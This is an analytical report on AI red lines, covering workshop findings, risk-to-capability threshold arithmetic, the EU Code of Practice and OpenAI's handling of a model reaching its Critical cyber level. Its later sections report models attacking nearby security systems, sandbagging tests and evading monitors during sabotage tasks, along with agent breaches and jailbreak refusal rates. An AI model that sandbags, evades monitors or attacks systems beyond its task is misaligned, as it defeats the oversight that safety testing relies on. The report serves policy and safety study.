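For weapons, participants wanted explicit human confirmation before any lethal attack. They also wanted to ban systems that cannot distinguish combatants from civilians or judge proportionality by weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. Unlike the usual capability red line, this ban applies to systems that lack an ability. A developer could comply by making the weapon more capable, so human confirmation has to be the main restraint.

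Participants doubted that anyone could verify whether a human had really reviewed a system's recommendation. A human may approve the recommendation without examining it, and an outsider would see the same signature either way.

Suppose a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. A careful officer who catches 15 of the errors approves 985 targets, while an officer who examines nothing approves all 1,000. An inspector who looked only at approval rates would see 98.5 per cent and 100 per cent, and a better system or a quieter week could easily explain the difference.

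The inspector could learn more from other records. If the officer approved all 1,000 targets in a ten-hour shift, each took 36 seconds on average, which is hardly enough time to check independent intelligence. An army could get even better evidence by inserting false targets into an exercise. Of 100 false targets, the careful officer in this example would reject about 75, while the other officer would reject none. "Meaningful" control could then be defined as catching a specified share of planted errors and spending a minimum time on each decision.

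This would turn a vague word into a trigger, but only for armies that let inspectors watch. Review might also be more rushed in combat, when the pressure to act quickly is greatest. Participants saw this pressure as a separate hurdle because governments fear that limiting themselves would give rivals an advantage. Some wanted to pursue the red line through existing UN talks on autonomous weapons, while others feared that non-democratic states would stall those talks or weaken the result.

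The same difficulty affects other domains. The red line on infrastructure allows AI to recommend an action that a human then carries out, and a judge could sign off on a prison sentence that software had chosen. Under "loss of control", participants expected governments and companies to claim that superficial human oversight was enough, on the grounds that winning the AI race was in everyone's interest. A red line that allows an activity "with human control" needs some test of that control, or superficial oversight will be enough to get around it.

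### What "notable support" means

Participants proposed candidate red lines and identified obstacles, but did not vote on the lines or rank them, and left the selection for later. The Future Society describes the lines as ideas that "gathered notable support" in group discussions but do not represent full consensus. It gives no figures for the support behind any of them, and does not report that the groups dropped a line because it was infeasible, unmeasurable or unclear.

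"Notable support" in a group discussion can come from only a few people. Suppose the 76 participants sat at eight tables, with nine or ten people at each. Six supporters would be a majority of their table but only 8 per cent of the room, and people at the other tables might never have heard the idea. A ballot at the end of the day would have shown whether the other participants agreed, and scoring each red line separately for feasibility, measurability and clarity would have shown why or why not.

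Participants reportedly agreed more on enforcement. The Future Society reports "strong consensus" for mandatory pre-deployment testing by evaluators fully independent of the industry. The consensus also covered cryptographic commitments, in which a developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its records before releasing a model. Records altered later would no longer match the fingerprint, so the method would expose a company that rewrote its test results, but not one that recorded false results from the start.

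One proposal was a market in independent oversight. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk and license private organisations to certify AI companies that met it. A company that failed could lose its licence to operate. The proposal specifies who does the testing and what happens to a company that fails, which most lists of red lines leave open. Its weak point is the certifiers' incentives, because a company that chooses and pays its own certifier can look for a lenient one. It also relies on governments to set the level of risk, which they had not managed to do since Seoul.

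Participants also broadly agreed that working through existing coalitions and laws was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. They suggested putting red lines into government purchasing rules, sector-specific regulations and model laws that countries could adapt. This approach is in tension with the Global Call's deadline of the end of 2026, but the participants' caution has since proved justified.

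### How the choice of people and headings shaped the list

The Future Society selected the participants and designed the session to build on its own campaign. People who oppose red lines had little reason to take part, as was also true of the survey of 166 experts. The discussion can therefore show which lines supporters of the approach favour, but it is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

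Individual participants can also influence a small group. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which specialises in how AI systems interact, took part in the Roundtable. It recounts in *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* that it argued for monitoring networks of agents as well as individual ones, for both red lines and incidents. A ban on secret coordination between AI systems appears under three of the seven headings. Other participants may have raised the subject too, but outsiders cannot tell because of the non-attribution rule. If a different specialist had attended, the group might have given a different danger the same emphasis.

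The organisers grouped the ideas into seven domains in the main text of their report, where they combined children's safety with manipulation, and eight in the annex, where they listed children's safety separately. Personalised manipulation appears under both "manipulation" and "human rights". Counting domains, or how often an idea appears, is therefore a poor way to measure an idea's importance.

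The list changed again in a shorter summary, The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), which covers the whole conference. It names five of the clusters of risk that participants discussed, and omits loss of control, children's safety and human rights. The summary is accurate because it introduces the five with the word "including", but someone who read only this summary would not learn that the experts had discussed AI escaping human control, one of the main concerns of the Global Call.

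Within nine months, researchers were using a heading from the workshop as a research criterion, although nobody had voted on it. The mapping of twenty jurisdictions, which has a co-author from The Future Society, draws on the Roundtable and another report for its definition of loss of control. The definition includes systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down. The researchers counted any legal provision on loss of control or CBRN uplift as relevant to general-purpose AI, even if the provision did not define such AI.

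### Six workshops and six domains

In their 2026 account of the campaign, the organisers count six workshops, including the London session. The others took place in New York in October 2025, at an AI research conference in Singapore, in New Delhi during India's AI Impact Summit, and twice in Paris. In the FAQ on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website, the organisers claim that the same six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop, and they see this as a sign of potential convergence. The table compares these domains with the London list, the conference summary and a shorter list from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, which represents national parliaments.

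| Domain | London session | Conference summary | Workshop series | Inter-Parliamentary Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chemical and biological only |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including risks to nuclear command |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children's safety | Yes, combined with manipulation | Not named | Yes | No |
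| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Control of critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human rights and justice | Yes | Not named | No | No |

"Independently" is too strong a word, because the workshop participants had probably read the Global Call. The New Delhi workshop had the same title as the London session, and the invitation posted by AI Safety Connect described it as building on the Call. The speakers included Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Segerie, who head the campaign's organising team. The campaign had also mentioned all six domains at its launch. Its original examples covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and loss of control, and the Call warned of large-scale manipulation, including of children.

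Identical results are also surprising given the workshops' purposes. CeSIA described an October event in New York, presumably the one in the FAQ, as a coordination workshop for leading AI companies, where it began to look for a minimum red line that all of them already supported. Company safety frameworks focus on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, so they are an unlikely starting point for a discussion of children's safety or autonomous weapons.

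Officials and experts met in New Delhi on 18 February 2026 to examine where red lines were already forming and where jurisdictions agreed. The announced speakers included Denmark's tech ambassador, a Brazilian foreign ministry adviser, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute and a member of the European Parliament. The six domains do not include surveillance or social scoring, though several of these governments have endorsed bans on them and a meeting that starts from existing law might be expected to give those bans more attention.

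The evidence for convergence is better for some domains than for others. The Beijing scientists listed weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and several forms of loss of control 18 months before the campaign began, so its influence cannot explain that agreement. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's list also includes these three dangers, as well as manipulation, and attributes them to independent expert assessments. But it then cites the Global Call, so it is not a wholly separate source. The workshops add less evidence on children's safety and autonomous weapons because the campaign had already raised both.

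Even when experts really agree on a domain, they may not agree on a red line. Two experts can both list "offensive cyber capabilities" and still disagree about which of them to ban. Listing a domain identifies the harm only in very broad terms, and identifying the harm is just the first of the six steps to a testable rule.

Critical infrastructure and human rights are missing from the organisers' six, and the FAQ does not explain why. The organisers may have treated infrastructure as part of cyber security, but a power company that hands control of its grid to an unreliable AI model creates a danger without attacking anyone. They may have left out human rights because CeSIA wanted to concentrate on severe international risks, and a court that lets software choose sentences mainly harms people in its own country. But that standard would also exclude some of the dangers to children. Poor social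 development is mostly a domestic problem, unlike sexual images of children, which circulate across borders.

Organisations that start from human rights would probably have drawn up a different list. Global Partners Digital (2026) defines red lines as prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, so human rights would be the basis of its whole list. The Future Society also helped organise a separate roundtable in New Delhi on the same day as the campaign's workshop. According to IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South*, the roundtable brought together more than 40 civil society organisations, researchers and others, and its co-organisers included Research ICT Africa and the Latin American group Derechos Digitales. If the organisers had included such gatherings in their series, human rights might well have stayed on the list.

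The six domains have nevertheless become the organisers' standard description of the problem, and The Future Society's *International AI Governance* page uses them to introduce its work. This is a reasonable way to organise a campaign, as long as readers understand that the domains were not chosen by a vote.

In November 2025, CeSIA planned to go beyond naming domains and propose "consensus thresholds" for unacceptable risk at a workshop during the next conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It feared that companies would otherwise set inadequate thresholds themselves. At the workshop, held at UNESCO in Paris in February 2026, participants discussed how to establish enforceable red lines. The campaign's FAQ, which the organisers revised after the workshop, still contains no agreed figure for how much risk is unacceptable.

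## Deriving a threshold from a tolerable level of risk

Even with an agreed figure for unacceptable risk, a developer would not know which models to withhold, because no laboratory test measures the yearly chance of a terrorist attack. Someone would have to convert the limit on risk into a limit on capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a way to do this.

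### From a risk limit to a capability limit

A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out the level of ability at which the estimated risk would reach the risk threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and developers test for it. Modeling every path to harm is extremely hard for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios.

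An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a government decides that an AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a major biological attack. Each year N groups attempt one, and each succeeds with probability p without AI. The model multiplies their chance of success by u. The expected number of successful attacks per year rises from N × p to N × p × u, and the limit applies to the difference:

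N × p × (u − 1) ≤ 0.0001

With numbers this small, the expected number of attacks is practically the same as the chance of one. If five groups try each year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, N × p is 0.0005 and u can be at most 1.2. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, u can be as high as 3. Nobody has measured p for an attack like this, and a tenfold error in p moves the threshold from a 20 per cent uplift to a tripling.

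A lower baseline allows more uplift because the limit applies to the absolute increase in risk, and tripling a tiny chance adds very little. Koessler and colleagues defend absolute limits by noting that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The table shows how far the permitted multiplier moves when one assumption changes.

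| Assumption | Highest permitted u if p is 1 in 10,000 | Highest permitted u if p is 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five attempts a year, limit of 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 3 |
| The model also prompts a sixth group to try | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Limit of 1 in 100,000 instead | 1.02 | 1.2 |

The second row matters because a chatbot could make an attack look feasible to people who would not otherwise have tried. At the higher baseline, one extra attempt a year uses up the whole allowance, even if the model gives the attackers no useful help.

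### Turning the multiplier into a test

The multiplier u describes a whole attack, but testers can usually examine only parts of one. Koessler and colleagues mention five stages of a biological attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If a group has to succeed at all five, and a model raises its chance at each by a quarter, its overall chance roughly triples (1.25^5 ≈ 3.05). To keep the overall multiplier at 1.2, the model would have to raise the chance of success at each stage by less than 4 per cent.

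An improvement that small is very hard to detect. Suppose 20 per cent of participants complete a test task without AI. By a standard calculation, researchers who want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, to 60 per cent, need a little over 20 people in each group. To detect a rise of one fifth, to 24 per cent, they need about 1,700 in each group. The stricter of the two derived thresholds therefore could not be enforced using an ordinary uplift study.

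No single organisation has all the numbers. Developers know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and how capable they are. To stop companies from picking a conveniently low p, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and have each assessor judge only one stage.

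They also leave open whether the baseline should include AI systems already on the market. If it does, the total risk can climb with each release, as Raman and colleagues warn. If ten models each add 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk left by the previous one, together they add 1 in 1,000 a year. A relative rule that let each model raise the attackers' chances by 20 per cent over the last one would be worse, because ten releases would multiply those chances by about six and, at the higher baseline, add roughly 1 in 385.

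For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds "inform" decisions but not determine them. They still want companies to set such thresholds, partly because a limit fixed in advance makes it harder to accept whatever risk the analysts later find. They also argue that companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that is, which can make a capability threshold too strict. OpenAI called its capability levels "risk thresholds", although it did not define them by likelihood and severity.

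The method is worth using even with poor data because it shows people what they disagree about. Two experts who want limits of 1.2 and 3 may tolerate the same level of risk but have different beliefs about p, which they would not discover by arguing more about the word "substantial".

### Whether aviation and nuclear limits carry over

Other industries have used numerical limits for decades. According to Koessler and colleagues, the chance of a failure that would prevent a US aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator has two limits for the risk that a plant kills a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Operators whose risk falls between two such limits usually have to reduce it until further reductions would cost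 grossly more than they are worth.

The British upper limit is the same number as the limit in the biological example, but it applies to the death of one person. Limits for accidents that kill many people are usually much lower. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Even the most lenient of these limits would reduce the permitted multiplier in the example to 1.002 at the higher baseline and 1.02 at the lower one. A regulator who adopted it would in effect ban any model that measurably helped attackers.

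The units are also hard to transfer to AI. A flight-hour and a plant-year are fixed amounts of exposure, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm over 12 months, to match the business year, but concede that this would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The area to count is also unclear, because people can use an AI model to cause harm anywhere, whereas the US nuclear limits consider individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. Many regulators accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual. If all 8 billion people faced that risk from AI, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year.

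A regulator also has to decide how many dangers share one limit. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, close to their total of 90 in a million. If the limit in the biological example also had to cover cyberattacks and loss of control, and were split equally among the three dangers, the permitted multipliers would fall from 1.2 and 3 to about 1.07 and 1.67.

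The biggest difference is in the evidence. Aviation regulators cannot confirm a rate of one in a billion per flight hour by counting crashes. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years on average to have one such failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, which they can observe. Jackson and colleagues trace the large-scale use of this approach to a 1975 US study of reactor safety, which broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events and estimated the probability of each.

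The "parts" of a biological or cyber attack include people who change their plans when a defence works. Jackson and colleagues add that the nuclear and aerospace methods assume engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI model. Breaking a disaster into steps and setting the limit in advance both carry over to AI, but the numbers used in those industries do not.

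Regulators chose those numbers less scientifically than their precision suggests. A few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis, but most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. This somewhat supports Segerie's argument that an arbitrary threshold can still be useful. But copying works best when the benefits are comparable, as when US regulators compared nuclear power with coal. Maritime regulators used the aviation industry's revenues to estimate how much benefit justifies a given risk. A similar estimate for AI would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery, because that value may never appear in a company's accounts.

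### The Berkeley recommendations

The report from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity uses conservative capability thresholds in place of the missing probabilities. Raman and colleagues would prefer explicit limits on likelihood and severity, but they call for "good, not perfect" thresholds while the data are poor. They held a roundtable and a workshop in late 2024, and after feedback they widened their scope beyond dangerous capabilities to include harms such as discrimination. The table summarises a recommendation for each of their eight categories.

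| Category | A recommended threshold, in brief | What a regulator would still have to define |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | The model is substantially more useful than existing sources for malicious use | How much more is "substantially" |
| Cyber operations | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks | What makes an attack "sophisticated" |
| Model autonomy | It can replicate itself or copy itself out of its developer's control | Under what conditions |
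| Persuasion and manipulation | It makes fraud or the theft of sensitive information more effective than existing techniques do | By how much |
| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators | How often, and about what |
| Toxicity | It complies with requests for illegal toxic content | Which country's law applies, and how many failures count |
| Discrimination | It fails industry fairness standards and produces a substantial disparity in outcomes | Which standard applies |
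| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace many jobs without adequate mitigations, leaving large groups destitute | How many jobs, and how to show that AI was the cause |

Raman and colleagues say that they do not draw red lines themselves and that regulators should add an explicit risk tolerance to each threshold. They give templates such as a rise of "x%" in the reach of misinformation. They suggest a figure only for discrimination, where a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between groups' outcomes usually indicates little disparity. A figure is easier to give there because auditors can count loans or job offers, whereas the risk of a future biological attack can only be estimated.

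Their threshold on jobs looks much like the ban that Habryka wrote as a parody seven months later, but it is narrower, since it applies only when people lose their livelihoods and have no adequate support. That condition makes it a poor capability threshold, because whether displaced workers end up destitute depends more on a country's welfare system than on the model.

The Berkeley team accepts that novices having dangerous knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if they had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. Without a reliable estimate of that chance, the team prefers to assume the worse case. The biological example supports this choice. If a regulator lets a model triple attackers' chances and the higher baseline is true, the model adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit. If the regulator permits only a 1.2-fold increase and the lower baseline is true, the rule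 blocks some acceptable models, such as one that doubles attackers' chances but adds a risk of only 1 in 20,000 a year. Blocking a model that could also help develop vaccines does real harm, but it is easier to reverse than an attack.

Raman and colleagues also suggest setting an earlier threshold for CBRN weapons than for cyberattacks, because new physical defences usually take longer and cost more than software patches. For self-replication, they want a threshold several levels below the red line. They hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, whereas Koessler and colleagues want regulators to weigh benefits when deciding what is intolerable. The two positions are compatible if regulators weigh the benefits before they set the limit. Otherwise, a company could argue that its model was useful enough to deserve an exception.

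Both papers argue that governments should have the final say. Raman and colleagues note that a rich country may be able to absorb damage to infrastructure that would be catastrophic in a poor one, so a company's tolerance for risk cannot represent everyone's. They cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment as soon as a model crossed one, though this does not show that companies would do so.

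### What the EU Code of Practice requires

In Europe, companies still choose the level of risk they will tolerate, but those that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must explain their choice. The European Commission says developers of the most advanced models can rely on the code's safety and security chapter to comply with their duties under the AI Act. According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories of that chapter commit to specifying criteria for when a risk is acceptable and using them to decide whether to develop, release or use a model.

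The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer's safety framework to describe and justify its acceptance criteria, including a series of risk tiers, and to outline the safeguards that each tier requires. The framework must also give an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached, and explain whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the developer's decision to proceed. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that the tiers must be measurable, defined by model capabilities and set in advance.

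If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The tiers are therefore capability thresholds, and a tier blocks release only when no safeguard makes the risk acceptable.

The duty to justify the criteria goes further than the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed only to explain how they had chosen their thresholds. A developer that follows the method of Koessler and colleagues would have to write down its estimate of p, which a regulator could question. But two companies could submit limits of 1.2 and 3 for the same danger, each with a reasonable argument, and the code gives no probability of harm for deciding between them.

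The EU's AI Office therefore needs enough staff to challenge weak justifications. The experts who led the chapter's drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people, according to the Future of Life Institute. They had assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's compute threshold. The required forecasts could help a small office, because they show which companies expect to reach a new tier soon.

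### Why thresholds remain qualitative

The code also asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and, in their 2026 analysis, found no consensus on what the state of the art is. They describe current thresholds as largely qualitative, based on capabilities, or both. One reason is that the people who write scenarios often work separately from those who estimate probabilities, so the scenarios have no numbers and the estimates cover whatever happens to have data.

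The gaps they identify closely match the terms of the biological example. The worst gap is in the baseline, which may become harder to measure. As attackers adopt AI for ordinary tasks, investigators will see fewer attacks carried out without it, and incident databases often do not record whether AI played a part. Researchers might then have to recruit people for trials to estimate uplift. Governments that want to know p should collect the data soon.

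Risk models also haven't been validated, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. The experts suggested checking parts of a model instead, for instance by comparing its estimate for one step of an attack with the result of an uplift trial. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones change the answer. In the biological example, this would show that p matters a great deal, but not what its true value is.

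Analysts can model only some of the ways an attack might happen, and leaving out the rest tends to make the total risk estimate too low. A low estimate may still be good enough for choosing between safeguards, since two models can produce different estimates of a risk and still show the same safeguard reducing it most. Setting a threshold is more demanding because it depends on the size of the risk. Jackson and colleagues conclude that threshold-setting may need conservative assumptions and upper estimates, which fits the Berkeley team's preference for a margin of safety.

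Some researchers have begun to estimate the numbers. In one cyber project that Jackson and colleagues describe, analysts estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. The biological example held the number of attackers and the frequency of attacks fixed, and ignored the damage. The cyber analysts linked these quantities to test scores by asking human experts and language models playing the part of experts. Asking language models is cheap, but it uses AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems built in much the same way, and nobody has shown that the resulting figures are accurate.

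Workshop participants also wanted independent checks and objected to any organisation auditing a company that pays it for other services. They discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares many independent models, but noted that governments have put political pressure on the panel's consensus process. An AI equivalent would also face commercial pressure.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues that governments should not wait for these problems to be solved. It proposes combining a limit on training compute with interim qualitative thresholds, such as a model's ability to replicate itself or assist biological synthesis, which experts would quantify where possible. It cites radiology and food safety as fields that have relied on expert consensus where experimental data were scarce.

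This is a reasonable way to begin, provided that someone has a duty to revise the thresholds. The experts at the 2026 workshop did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but most thought that updates should not only follow a schedule but also respond to new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. For a threshold like the one in the biological example, a credible new estimate of p should also prompt a revision, since it could change the permitted uplift more than any new test of the model would.

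## A company threshold that was reached: OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability

To show Habryka a red line that was ready for use, Segerie took one from OpenAI's safety framework. It is the Critical level for cyber capability, which covers models that can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. CeSIA later proposed merging company limits like this one into a common minimum. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

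### How OpenAI chooses which dangers to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria that a danger must meet before the company tracks it:

- **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
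- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

OpenAI sets a High and a Critical level of capability for each danger it tracks, tests its models against those levels, and prepares safeguards. The table shows how OpenAI classified several dangers that appear on lists of red lines.

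| Danger | OpenAI's decision in April 2025 | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Meets all five criteria |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Meets all five criteria |
| Self-replication | Research only | Accounts of how it would cause harm are not yet mature enough |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Nobody can study them fully without classified information |
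| Underperforming in tests | Research only | It could make tests of other dangers invalid |
| Persuasion | Neither | It does not fit the criteria, and many solutions lie with society at large |

Self-replication was on both the Beijing and the World Economic Forum lists, but it did not meet OpenAI's criteria. Unlike the scientists' lists, OpenAI's five criteria are meant to select dangers for which a company should prepare, and a danger that meets all five gets tests and safeguards. Justifying a public prohibition also requires showing that safeguards would not be enough.

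Two of OpenAI's criteria resemble the Forum's: "measurable" is close to clarity, and "severe" overlaps with obvious unacceptability. OpenAI's bar for severity is very high, however, with a financial minimum more than a hundred times the $1 billion in California's Senate Bill 53. Almost everyone finds AI-generated sexual images of children unacceptable, but these images would not meet that bar, and OpenAI deals with such harms under other policies. None of OpenAI's criteria corresponds to the Forum's third, universality, because a company's policy binds only that company.

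"Net new" would be a poor criterion for a law. Governments ban fraud even though it long predates AI, and social scoring would be no more acceptable if a city did it on paper. The criterion makes more sense for a company deciding what to test, and the fixed 2021 baseline prevents the release-by-release increase in risk that Raman and colleagues warned about.

The problem arises again when OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs, because its advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it publicly acknowledges doing so, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the competitor.

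The last criterion has drawn the sharpest criticism. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) could find no other technical reason for excluding persuasion, and feared that OpenAI would put off dealing with some dangers until it was too late. His objection is even stronger for public red lines, because a list chosen by OpenAI's criteria would probably leave out harms to children that build up over years, which worried participants in the London workshop.

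### What "many" and "hardened" mean

A model reaches the Critical level for cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can use tools, without human help, to find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is that the model can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

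The framework does not define "many", "hardened" or "critical", and explains "novel" only by example. "Hardened" is a particular problem because the High level already includes automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI's later explanations make the two levels even more similar. *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that might develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The levels seem to differ mainly in how many systems the model can attack and how much human guidance it needs.

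OpenAI published some of its evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether it can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

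These are serious attacks, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. A regulator could, for example, list 20 fully updated systems, including browsers, bank software and power-grid controllers, and count how many a model could break into within a week. If Astra broke into only the two that OpenAI described, it would reach a threshold of two but fall far short of ten. OpenAI may have had evidence from more systems, and its framework lets it judge by all the evidence together instead of a count.

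Later results don't clarify what "hardened" means. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and classed both as Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that no model successfully attacked a fully protected target in an outside evaluation, and that the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. If "hardened" meant "fully protected", that evaluation would count against classing either model as Critical.

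OpenAI therefore seems to have read its own vague wording strictly, which is to its credit. But a company that wanted to avoid delaying a product could have used the same words to argue that its model was still at the High level.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI had already tightened its security because its agents breached Hugging Face in July, although it says Astra was not involved in the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also required monitoring whenever Astra worked as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

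On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of Astra workloads. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

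OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in a single post that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with access for more defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might mistakenly block other users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

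The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. In tests with prompts written to get round its safety training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further defences, including software that blocks suspicious requests and staff who investigate accounts.

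OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack nearby security systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in tests without being detected when told to, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable in other settings.

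### Whether OpenAI kept to its framework

The framework has several provisions for the Critical level, and OpenAI's record differs between them.

| Provision | What OpenAI did | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls, and continued the rest | Unclear |
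| Have safeguards during development that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Added isolation, monitoring and tests of the model's conduct | Yes, in OpenAI's own judgment |
| Have such safeguards before release | Trained the model to refuse more requests, monitored its use and restricted access | Yes, in OpenAI's own judgment |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Promised a revision on 18 August and released Astra under the existing thresholds | No |

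The first provision made the limit attractive to campaigners. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework uses the word "halt", and OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra.

Whether this broke the rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal announcement on 1 September, OpenAI never had to halt, because it declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI could argue that it had specified the new controls that day. That argument is not fully convincing, because the company said on 18 August that it had defined stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, while some Astra training continued.

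The later date also fits badly with OpenAI's usual practice. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that the model had done so. On that basis, the duty should have begun by 7 August.

Nobody outside the company can settle the question, because the framework does not define what a Critical standard would contain. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards only for the High level, and the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called even that standard "super vague". Under the September announcement, safeguards for Critical models are meant to stop attackers from misusing them and to detect and contain harmful actions by the models themselves, but the announcement does not specify how often either safeguard may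 fail.

OpenAI also judges its own compliance. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts may test a model or its safeguards but cannot stop a release.

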